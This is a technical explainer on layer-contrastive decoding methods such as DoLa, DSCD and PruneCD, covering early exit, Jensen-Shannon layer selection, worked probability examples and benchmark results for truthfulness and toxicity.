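# Choosing Internal Layers as Constraints in Decoding for Language Model Safety

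## Reading and contrasting the layers of a language model

Layer-contrastive decoding methods change what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model computes each next word through a stack of layers, and a provisional prediction already exists partway up the stack. These methods compare that provisional prediction with the final one and use the difference to adjust the choice of word. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) targets false statements, and DSCD (Dong and colleagues, 2025) builds on it to target toxic output. Both methods depend critically on which layers they pick. Understanding why requires knowing what a layer contains and what a prediction from the middle of a model represents.

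### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding method is the rule that chooses the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the computation runs again.

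Between input and output lie the layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. The model first converts each token into a vector, the hidden state, which in that model is a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum, to which every layer adds its own result. Writing $h_j$ for the hidden state after layer $j$ and $F_j$ for what layer $j$ computes,

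$$h_j = h_{j-1} + F_j(h_{j-1}).$$

After the final layer $N$, the output head $\phi$ converts the hidden state into one score per token (a logit), and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$q_N(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h_N))_x.$$

### Early exit

Every hidden state in the stack has the same length, so nothing in the arithmetic reserves the output head for the last one. Early exit means applying the head to the hidden state of an inner layer $j$:

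$$q_j(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h_j))_x.$$

Early exit at layer $j$ gives that layer's own next-token distribution, which is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers contributed nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that early exit amounts to setting all later updates to zero, since the final hidden state equals $h_j$ plus the sum of those updates.

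Such a prediction need not make sense. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the technique for GPT-2 as the "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT* (2020), pointed out that one could build a network with exactly the same outputs in which every layer first rotates the hidden state in some arbitrary way. No information would be lost, but the output head would return nonsense at every layer except the top. This is less likely when each layer adds its result to the hidden state. A layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, so the layers tend to share one coordinate system unless training favours a change. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. The post offers this as a plausible explanation, not a proof, and leaves unexplained why the input token almost disappears from GPT-2's predictions after the very first layer.

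The predictions read from GPT-2's inner layers are often wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an", they include "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", an inner layer predicts "million", while the model's final prediction is a comma. When the next word should be a repeat of the rare word "plasma", the right token ranks first only in the last few layers.

Chuang and colleagues build their method on this kind of late rise in probability. They illustrate it with a sentence whose correct completion is "Olympia", the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because a well-known city fits the sentence grammatically. "Olympia" starts low and climbs as the upper layers add factual information. The two words may have similar final probabilities, but only the probability of "Olympia" has grown across the layers, so a method that rewards growth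 would favour it.

Early exit works better on some models than others. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable readings before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. Even readings that look reasonable can be systematically biased towards certain words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B this bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. Belrose and colleagues propose the tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer to map its hidden state into the form the output head uses. This considerably lowers both the bias and the error. DoLa applies the output head without this correction, so it needs no training but is prone to these faults. The additive picture holds most cleanly for models that normalise the input to each block rather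 than the sum after it, as almost all recent transformers do, according to *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024).

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

To choose a layer by how much its prediction differs from the final one, a method needs a number for the difference. The usual starting point is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

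which depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B. The final layer gives them probabilities $P = (0.9,\ 0.1)$ and an inner layer gives $Q = (0.5,\ 0.5)$. Then $D(P\|Q)$ is 0.53 bits and $D(Q\|P)$ is 0.74 bits. The KL divergence also has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite when $Q$ gives zero probability to a token that $P$ allows.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average $M$:

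$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

In the example, $M = (0.7,\ 0.3)$, $D(P\|M) = 0.168$ and $D(Q\|M) = 0.126$. Half the sum of the two divergences gives a JSD of 0.147 bits. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change the JSD. It is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the distributions share no tokens. A second inner layer with probabilities $(0.8,\ 0.2)$ has a JSD of only 0.014 bits from the final layer, so a rule that selects the layer with the largest divergence would pick the one with the even split.

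JSD measures how much a layer's predictions differ from the final layer's, but not why they differ. The difference may be large because the model adds a fact in later layers, or because the output head decodes the earlier layer's states poorly.

### From two models to two layers

The idea of subtracting one prediction from another is older than DoLa. Liu and colleagues used it against toxic language in 2021, in a method called DExperts. The version that DoLa adapts came a year later and had nothing to do with safety. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted better long-form text. Searching for the most probable continuation gives short and repetitive passages, while sampling drifts off the topic. They observed that small models have the same failings as large ones, only more often. So they ran a large model (the "expert", for instance OPT with 13 billion parameters)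 next to a small one of the same family (the "amateur", OPT with 125 million) and scored each token by

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x).$$

In the worked example, the large model puts most of its weight on repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. The subtraction moves "1961" to the top. But small models also get much of grammar and common sense right, so penalising everything they predict would harm the text. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a fraction α = 0.1 of the top token's. Human raters judging coherence preferred the method's output 2.6 times as often as that of nucleus sampling, a standard sampling method.

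The choice of the weak model, or amateur, matters a great deal. Li and colleagues got the best text when the amateur was much smaller than the large model, but quality fell when they used simple word-count models, which make too many errors of their own to isolate those of the large model. Chuang and colleagues also had trouble finding a suitable amateur. They tried models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, and none gave a significant improvement.

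DoLa replaces the second model with an inner layer of the first. The final layer serves as the expert and an early-exit distribution serves as the amateur, so the score is the log-ratio $\log q_N(x) - \log q_j(x)$. Autocontrastive decoding, which Gera and colleagues published the same year, does something similar in small models but fine-tunes extra output heads for the early layers.

An inner layer is only partly analogous to a small model. The small model was trained to predict the next token, whereas the inner layer only had to be useful to the layers above it. *PruneCD* (2025) reports a case in which the early-exit distribution is almost flat, with a probability of about 0.00001 for every token, and explains that early exit skips the final stage in which the upper layers sharpen the prediction. Li and colleagues had already noted that contrastive decoding with a uniform amateur reduces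 to ordinary decoding, because it subtracts the same constant from every score. *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* (2024) traces DoLa's failure on multilingual text to inner layers whose predictions are in a different language from the final output.

Most decoding methods for safety add something from outside the model. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. DExperts steers with one model of the desired style and another of the unwanted style, PPLM adds attribute classifiers, MIL-Decoding computes a toxicity score for each token, and SafeDecoding uses a specially trained expert model. Layer contrast needs only one model and one pass through it. On LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, DoLa increased decoding time by 1 to 8 per cent and memory use by about one per cent or less.

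Shorter running time is probably not the main advantage of layer contrast, though. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that two-model contrast doubles the computation, but this holds only for models of similar size. An amateur of 125 million parameters is about one per cent the size of a 13-billion-parameter expert, and Li and colleagues accordingly report very little overhead. Two-model contrast can also use little extra memory. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes DetoxiGen, which makes its "detoxifier" from the main model by training 100 artificial tokens to put in front of the prompt. DetoxiGen still needs both training, on around 160,000 comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, and a second pass through the model at each step, whereas layer contrast needs neither.

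An experiment by Niu and colleagues also gives some support to contrasting a model with itself. They paired generators and detoxifiers of different sizes, and the pairs built on the same underlying model reduced toxicity most reliably, perhaps because the two models' distributions are more compatible. But their detoxifier had learned to write toxic text, so its prediction contained what they wanted to remove. Nobody has trained an inner layer to do that. Experiments would have to show whether some layer still holds a usable "toxic" prediction, and the answer depends on what one means by toxic.

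### Toxic wording, harmful compliance and hallucination

Work on safer decoding deals with at least three different faults, and it is easy to take progress on one for progress on all.

Toxicity concerns wording, and Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, define it as offensive, hateful or biased content and call it inherently subjective. In the common test, a model continues the opening of a sentence 25 times, and a classifier scores each continuation. Niu and colleagues report that at least one of the 25 continuations reached a toxicity score of 0.5 for 52% of prompts with GPT-2 large, and for 11.5% when DetoxiGen was applied. Their prompts were sentence fragments from web pages, and the test includes no requests for anything dangerous.

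A toxicity classifier can miss harmful compliance, which occurs when a model carries out a request it ought to refuse. For example, a model might give instructions for making a poison in courteous language. The relevant measure is the defence success rate, the share of responses to adversarial prompts that a classifier labels as safe. Many of these prompts are jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals.

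Wang and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean plausible but factually incorrect content. Chuang and colleagues define it more narrowly, as content that deviates from facts the model saw in training, and they concede that DoLa cannot correct misinformation that was already in the training data. In one of their examples, which involves no offensive or harmful content, ordinary decoding dates the signing of the Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776, while DoLa gives August 2.

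Reducing one fault can leave another unchanged or even make it worse. An accurate recipe for a poison contains no hallucination, and making it more accurate makes it more dangerous. Autocontrastive decoding was meant to produce more varied and coherent text, but Gera and colleagues themselves reported that it increased hallucinations. A model can also improve on all three counts by declining to answer. Chuang and colleagues observe that a model that always replies "I have no comment" gets a perfect score for truthfulness and zero for informativeness. The same reply would count as non-toxic and as a successful defence. A gain in safety is therefore hard to interpret without also measuring how the usefulness of the answers changed.

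### What a method has to decide

A layer-contrastive method must specify which inner layers are eligible. DoLa considers only every other layer within one section of the stack. In MPT-7B, whose output head shares its weights with the input embedding, Chuang and colleagues also exclude the embedding, because applying that head to it would roughly return the input token.

The method then needs a rule for choosing among the candidate layers. One rule is to choose the layer with the largest JSD from the final layer. Another is to try every layer on a set of practice questions and keep the one that scores best. A method aimed at toxicity can instead use the layer where hidden states for safe and unsafe answers are furthest apart. These rules use different criteria, so they may select different layers. The designer also has to decide whether to apply the rule once, before the model goes into use,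 or at every token, on the assumption that a name or a date needs a different contrast layer from the word "the".

Subtracting a layer's prediction makes the tokens that layer favours less likely, and adding it makes them more likely. A method that combines several inner layers, such as DSCD, therefore has to choose a sign for each. A wrong sign could make the text more toxic. Niu and colleagues note that flipping the sign of DetoxiGen's correction steers the text towards the detoxifier's style, which in their case is toxic.

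## What subtracting one layer's prediction does to the next word

After choosing a contrast layer, a method must combine that layer's prediction with the final layer's. DoLa does this with a log-ratio score, a plausibility cut-off and a softmax, all taken from two-model contrastive decoding. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same operations to toxic text. These operations determine which contrast layers can change the next word.

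### Score, cut-off and softmax

Let $q_N$ be the final layer's distribution and $q_M$ the contrast layer's. Each token $x$ receives the score

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w), \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The condition in the first line is the plausibility cut-off. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a token stays in the running only if its final-layer probability is at least a tenth of the top token's. The softmax then turns the scores back into probabilities. Since it exponentiates each score, the logarithm disappears, and the output for a surviving token is simply its ratio divided by the sum of all surviving ratios:

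$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{q_N(x)/q_M(x)}{\sum_{w\ \text{survives}} q_N(w)/q_M(w)}.$$

Suppose the final layer gives tokens A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the contrast layer gives them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The cut-off is 0.05, so all three remain candidates. Dividing each token's final-layer probability by its contrast-layer probability gives 0.71, 2 and 1. Dividing these ratios by their sum, 3.71, gives output probabilities of about (0.19, 0.54, 0.27). Greedy decoding now chooses B, whose probability doubled from the contrast layer to the final layer, instead of A.

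C had the same probability at both layers and still rose from 0.1 to 0.27. The score depends only on how much a token's probability changed between the layers, not on its final-layer probability. For any two surviving tokens, B ends up more probable than A when $q_N(B)/q_N(A)$ is greater than $q_M(B)/q_M(A)$. Here B is 0.8 times as likely as A at the final layer but only 0.29 times as likely at the contrast layer, so B ends up more probable.

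Some later methods weaken the subtraction. *PruneCD* multiplies the contrast layer's log-probability by a factor λ, set between 0.1 and 0.3 for most question-answering tasks. With λ = 0.1, the probabilities in the example become about (0.47, 0.42, 0.11), and A remains the most likely. B becomes more likely than A only when λ exceeds about 0.18.

### What the cut-off prevents

Chuang and colleagues describe two errors that using the ratio alone would cause. In the first, which they call a false positive, an implausible token gets the highest score. For example, a fourth token, D, might have a probability of 0.0001 at the final layer and 0.000001 at the contrast layer. Such tiny values are unstable from layer to layer, so the difference means little. But the ratio is 100, so without the cut-off D would get about 96% of the output probability.

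A false negative is the loss of an obvious word. After "the United States of", the token "America" might have a probability of 0.95 at both layers, which gives a ratio of 1. Another token that rose from 0.01 to 0.03 has a ratio of 3, so without a cut-off it would be three times as likely as "America" to appear. With α at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.095, which leaves "America" as the only candidate. The same happens whenever the top token has more than $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the probability, or 91% for this α. All other tokens together then have less than α times its probability, so the cut-off removes them and the contrast cannot change the word.

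The cut-off does not stop an unlikely token that passes it from outranking a more likely one. When the top token has a final probability of 0.5, a token with 0.06 passes. If the contrast layer gave that token 0.005 and the top token 0.5, the unlikely token would outrank the top one by twelve to one. Whether that corrects an error or introduces one depends entirely on the contrast layer.

The cut-off also needs adjusting in multiple-choice tests, where a program scores complete answers written in advance. One excluded token would give its whole answer a score of minus infinity, so Chuang and colleagues replace minus infinity with −1000.

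### Flat and identical contrast layers

Now let the contrast layer be uniform, with probability $1/V$ for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Every ratio becomes $V \cdot q_N(x)$, and the factor $V$ cancels:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{V q_N(x)}{\sum_{w\ \text{survives}} V q_N(w)} = \frac{q_N(x)}{\sum_{w\ \text{survives}} q_N(w)}.$$

Subtracting a flat layer's prediction leaves the final distribution unchanged, apart from the tokens that the cut-off removes. In the example, the output is again (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the final layer had given (0.56, 0.40, 0.04), C would have fallen below the cut-off of 0.056, and the other two would have been rescaled to 0.58 and 0.42. In both cases, greedy decoding would produce the same word as before. Using more flat layers doesn't help. DSCD's denominator adds two layers and subtracts a third, and if all three are uniform, the result is also $1/V$.

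If the contrast layer's prediction is identical to the final layer's, every ratio is 1, and all tokens that passed the cut-off become equally likely, (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) in the example. The output then retains no information from the final prediction except which tokens passed.

A contrast layer therefore constrains the output only if it scores some plausible tokens higher than others, and only to the extent that its scores differ from the final layer's. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) uses a variant for T5, an encoder-decoder model, which keeps the final layer's logits and adds λ times their difference from the contrast layer's. With a flat contrast layer and λ = 1, the example's probabilities become (0.60, 0.38, 0.02). The prediction is sharper, but the inner layer has no effect on the order of the tokens, which stays the same.

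### How flat the early-exit predictions are

*PruneCD* measured whether DoLa's contrast layers carry such preferences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta. On 1,000 questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the early-exit predictions had an average entropy of 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

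The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, so an entropy of 11.75 could be in bits or nats. In bits, it would correspond to an even choice among about 3,400 of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. In nats (natural logarithm), it would mean an almost completely flat distribution, since a uniform distribution over 128,000 tokens has an entropy of ln 128,000 = 11.76. The unit is almost certainly nats, because the paper's worked example uses a probability of about 0.00001 per token, close to the uniform value of 1/128,000, or 0.000008. The full model's entropy of 1.37 nats corresponds to an even choice among about four tokens.

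The contrast layer's prediction still carries a faint signal when it is nearly uniform. The entropy of such a distribution falls short of the maximum by about half the variance of the logits. A gap of 0.01 nats therefore implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.15 in the logits, so two typical tokens differ in probability by a factor of about 1.2. Subtracting such a layer can change the order of two tokens that have almost equal probability at the final layer, but it does little else. *PruneCD* also counted how many of the final layer's 25 most probable tokens appeared in the early-exit top 25. The average was 0.43, compared with about 0.005 expected by chance, so the early-exit ranking carries some information about the final layer's likely tokens, but very little.

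### Why the greatest divergence can select a flat layer

DoLa's selection rule may make this worse, because it picks the candidate layer with the largest JSD from the final layer. Suppose the final layer gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and gives the other 127,997 tokens zero. One candidate is the informative layer from the first example, and another assigns equal probability to every token in the vocabulary.

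The uniform layer's distribution barely overlaps with $q_N$. On the three plausible tokens, the average distribution $M$ is almost half of $q_N$, so $D(q_N \| M)$ is almost $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. On the remaining tokens, $M$ is exactly half of the uniform distribution, so the uniform layer's divergence from $M$ is also almost 1 bit. The JSD averages the two divergences, so it is just below its maximum of 1 bit. For the informative layer, $M$ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the two divergences are 0.035 and 0.039 bits, and the JSD is 0.037 bits.

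| Contrast layer | JSD from the final layer | Output for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Informative: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.037 bits | 0.19, 0.54, 0.27 |
| Uniform over 128,000 tokens | over 0.999 bits | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 |
| Identical to the final layer | 0 bits | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The rule picks the uniform layer by a factor of 27, even though subtracting its prediction changes nothing. Chuang and colleagues wanted a large divergence because it suggests that the model substantially revises its prediction after that layer. The identical layer in the last row shows that they had reason to avoid very small values. But a high JSD only means that the two distributions share little probability, which can happen whether the layer clearly prefers "Seattle" or has no preference.

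The layers that DoLa selects fit this calculation. *PruneCD* found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa consistently selected the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the stack and layer 0 when they were the lower half. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, saw the same pattern in the older LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa selected layer 16, the lowest candidate, in over 80% of cases. They didn't measure the entropy of the early-exit predictions, so their result doesn't show whether that layer's prediction is flat.

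Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, distributes an implementation of DoLa that probably strengthens the preference. It reverses the arguments in the definition of JSD, computing $D(M \| q_N)$ and $D(M \| q_j)$ instead of $D(q_N \| M)$ and $D(q_j \| M)$. The reversed version has no upper limit. If the final layer gives each implausible token a probability of $10^{-12}$, the uniform layer in the example scores about 8.6 bits instead of 1, while the informative layer stays at 0.04.

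### Information that the output head cannot decode

A layer can contain information even if its prediction is flat. The output head computes a token's logit by taking the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed vector for that token, so the logit depends on both the size and the direction of the hidden state.

Size matters because the softmax responds to differences between logits. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). If the hidden state is twenty times smaller, the logits are (0.1, 0.05, 0) and the probabilities (0.35, 0.33, 0.32). The order is the same, but hardly any preference remains. Models normally guard against this with a normalisation step that rescales the hidden state just before the output head. Belrose and colleagues include the step in their formula for early exit:

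$$\text{logits}_j = \text{LayerNorm}(h_j)\, W_U,$$

where $W_U$ is the output head's matrix. The Hugging Face code has no such step for the inner layers. It passes their hidden states straight to the output head and compares the result with the model's normal, normalised output. *PruneCD* used Hugging Face's implementation of DoLa for its generation tests, so the flatness it measured may partly come from the missing normalisation. That could explain why even the highest early-exit logits in its worked example were below 0.3. It explains the poor overlap of the top-25 lists less well, since rescaling alone leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. The normalisation step does also weight each coordinate separately, which can alter the order to some extent.

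The direction of the hidden state is harder to correct. For example, if a hidden state has two numbers, the output head could have the vector (1, 0) for token A and (−1, 0) for token B. A layer could record "A" as (0, 5) and "B" as (0, −5). Both states contain the answer, but both tokens get a logit of 0 because the second number doesn't affect the logits. If later layers turn (0, 5) into (5, 0), the logits become 5 and −5, and A has a probability of more than 99.99%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives positional information as a realistic case, since an early layer may store it in directions that don't affect the logits.

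Belrose and colleagues measured how the directions change in Pythia-12B. They compared the pattern of variation in the hidden states at each pair of layers, and found that the further apart two layers are, the less alike the patterns. The last layer often changes sharply from those before it. A few coordinates with very large values, which appear at some layers and not at others, distort the readings further. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a trained matrix $A_j$ and a constant $b_j$ to the hidden state before early exit:

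$$\text{TunedLens}_j(h_j) = \text{LayerNorm}(A_j h_j + b_j)\, W_U.$$

The constant approximates what the skipped layers add on average, and the matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training takes 250 steps and minimises the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's own final prediction. It does not use the correct next word, so it does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

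The lower error of the translated predictions suggests that inner layers hold much information that plain early exit misses. To check that this information came from the model and not from the lens, Belrose and colleagues identified the directions in the model's hidden states that most influenced the lens's readings, and removed them. Those directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, a lens trained on LLaMA-13B worked about as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from LLaMA-13B, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself, which is convenient for safety work because it mostly concerns chat models.

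The correction does not always make hidden states easier to interpret. *LatentLens* (2026) applied it to the hidden states that represent parts of an image in models that accept pictures. The share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one combination of language model and image encoder, and fell in the other three. The tuned lens also learns to imitate the final layer, and the better it does so, the closer the contrast comes to the identical layer in the table. Its predictions are therefore useful for contrastive decoding only if they still show the layer's own errors.

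### Contrasting with a pruned copy

*PruneCD* makes the weaker prediction by removing a few layers from the middle of the model and running the rest, rather than by exiting early. The hidden state still passes through the upper layers and the usual normalisation before it reaches the output head. On average, these pruned predictions had an entropy of 2.27 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about ten tokens, and shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model.

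To choose which layers to remove, the method first halves the search by considering only layers that the model can lose with little harm to its general ability to predict text. It then switches off these layers one at a time and measures how far accuracy falls on TruthfulQA validation questions. It removes the layers whose absence lowers accuracy most, between three and eight of them in the 8-billion-parameter model. The reduced model should still write well but make more factual errors, a weakness that the subtraction can exploit. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were as follows (in per cent).

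| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | Pruned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice with one correct answer | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step reasoning | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

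The largest gain, on TruthfulQA, is also the least reliable. The model is prompted to answer "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. With the pruned copy, it often also explained why it was uncertain, and the automatic judges then rated the reply as informative as well as true. On the two sets of plain factual questions, the method improved on greedy decoding by only about half a percentage point. The mathematics result is more persuasive because the layers were selected on TruthfulQA, not on mathematics. Mistral-7B-Instruct also improved in mathematics, from 51.6% to 54.1%, although it lost almost five points on one of the TruthfulQA multiple-choice scores.

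If the prediction from DoLa's contrast layer was nearly uniform, DoLa's answers should have been close to those of greedy decoding, so its first result in the table is puzzling. A few nearly tied words may explain the difference, since one different word at the start can redirect a whole answer. DoLa's repetition penalty may also have contributed. The comparison therefore supports the pruned copy as a better source of contrast, but it doesn't establish that the near uniformity of DoLa's contrast layer is the reason.

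With the pruned copy running in the same batch as the full model, decoding produced 33.7 tokens per second, compared with 35.8 for greedy decoding and 30.8 for DoLa. DoLa's slowdown here is larger than the 1 to 8 per cent that Chuang and colleagues reported. Sakai and colleagues also found a larger slowdown, with DoLa taking 1.24 times as long as ordinary decoding on LLaMA-7B. None of these tests measured toxicity or resistance to jailbreaks.

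### How closely inner layers match the final layer in newer models

DoLa's original experiments used the first LLaMA models, and inner layers may behave differently in later ones. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, aiming to save computation by stopping at an inner layer. They ran eight models on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks and compared every inner layer with the final one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

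In Llama2-7B, released in 2023, the similarity rises early and smoothly. In Llama3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen models, it stays low through most of the layers and climbs steeply near the end. Wei and colleagues compute a summary score between 0 and 1 that combines the similarity of the logits with the share of layers that exiting early would skip. Llama2-7B scores 0.52, Llama3-8B 0.46 and Qwen2-7B 0.36. They conclude that early exit suits newer generations less well, but their figures are mixed. Within the Qwen family, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, has the highest score of the general-purpose models, at 0.59.

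Wei and colleagues' evidence on training is perhaps more relevant to safety. Across Pythia-12B's published training checkpoints, the middle layers moved away from the final output. In Qwen3-4B, the logits came into line with the final layer's at a later layer in the instruction-tuned version than in the base model. They attribute this difference to instruction tuning, which directly optimises the final output. Safety methods usually run on instruction-tuned models, so early exit may decode the inner layers of these models less well than those of base models.

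Contrast depends on some disagreement between layers, so a layer with low similarity to the final layer can still be useful. *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping* describes inner layers that predict words in a different language from the final output. Such a prediction can be readable but give little information about the words that survive the cut-off. Qwen2-7B's logit similarity is low or negative in most layers, yet Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on an instruction-tuned version of it. If a layer's logits run opposite to the final layer's, subtracting them mostly reinforces the tokens that the final layer already ranked highest.

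## The hallucination layer

Among the candidate layers, the hallucination layer is the one whose next-token distribution has the greatest JSD from the final layer's:

$$H = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j),$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the set of candidates. Chuang and colleagues introduced this rule in DoLa and called the selected layer "premature". Dong and colleagues use the same formula in DSCD, but they call the result the hallucination layer and describe it as the place "where hallucinated tokens are concentrated".

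"Premature" implies only that the model has not finished its computation, whereas "hallucination" implies that the layer's prediction is false. The formula cannot show that the prediction is false, because it compares two distributions without using the correct answer. DSCD's definition also allows any layer below the final one to be a candidate, including layer 0 (the word embedding), whereas DoLa considers one section of the stack at a time.

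### The argument for contrasting with it

DoLa's rationale rests on three premises:

- Facts enter the prediction mainly in the upper layers.
- The final layer therefore holds the most factual knowledge.
- The layer that differs most from the final one holds guesses that are "plausible but less factual".

If all three are true, subtracting the inner layer's prediction weakens the guesses and leaves the facts.

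To support the claim that facts emerge in the later layers, Chuang and colleagues cite research on BERT, an older language model, which found grammatical information in the lower layers, information about meaning in the higher ones, and "knowledge neurons" near the top. They also cite work that changed a model's stored facts by editing particular feed-forward blocks. This work shows that facts are stored in specific places, but not that those places are in the later layers.

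Their own evidence comes from LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. They asked it who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year, and measured the JSD between the final layer and every second layer below it. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the JSD stayed very high even in the upper layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, it became very small from the middle layers onwards. They conclude that the model's predictions for easy words stop changing much early on, while its predictions for names and dates are still changing near the top.

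Chuang and colleagues ran a larger test on 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators had marked the names. For each token, they recorded which layer diverged most from the final one.

| Most divergent layer in LLaMA-7B | Tokens in names | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (word embedding) | 35.6% | 75.6% |
| Layers 2 to 18 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Layers 20 to 30 | 59.3% | 22.1% |

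The contrast between names and other words is clear, although the test is noisy. It used human-written text, so the model may have predicted an ordinary word where the text had a name.

The newer name, "hallucination layer", does not fit layer 0 well. The embedding layer precedes all attention blocks, so in LLaMA its state depends only on the current token. Its early-exit prediction after the word "was" is therefore the same in every sentence and cannot contain a plausible but false answer about Nigerian laureates. Yet the table shows that a rule allowed to choose any layer would choose layer 0 for three quarters of the ordinary words. DSCD's rule is allowed to choose any layer, so it would probably often select the embedding in Llama-2 as well if that model behaves like its predecessor.

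A high JSD near the top layers also does not show that the earlier guess was false. If the final layer predicts "Olympia", an inner layer that favours "located" can diverge from it as much as one that favours "Seattle", but only "Seattle" is a factual error. Supporting the premise would require comparing the inner layers' top tokens with the correct answers.

### Results in 2023

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes TruthfulQA as a set of 817 questions, each with one best answer, several correct answers and several incorrect ones. In the multiple-choice version, MC1 is the share of questions on which the best answer scores higher than every false one, and MC2 is the average share of probability given to the true options. In FACTOR, the model must pick the one accurate continuation of a passage out of four. Each cell shows the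 percentage score for ordinary decoding, then for DoLa.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true | 30.4 → 42.1 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 50.2 → 54.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers: true and informative | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
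| FACTOR, news | 58.3 → 62.0 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 63.6 → 66.2 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
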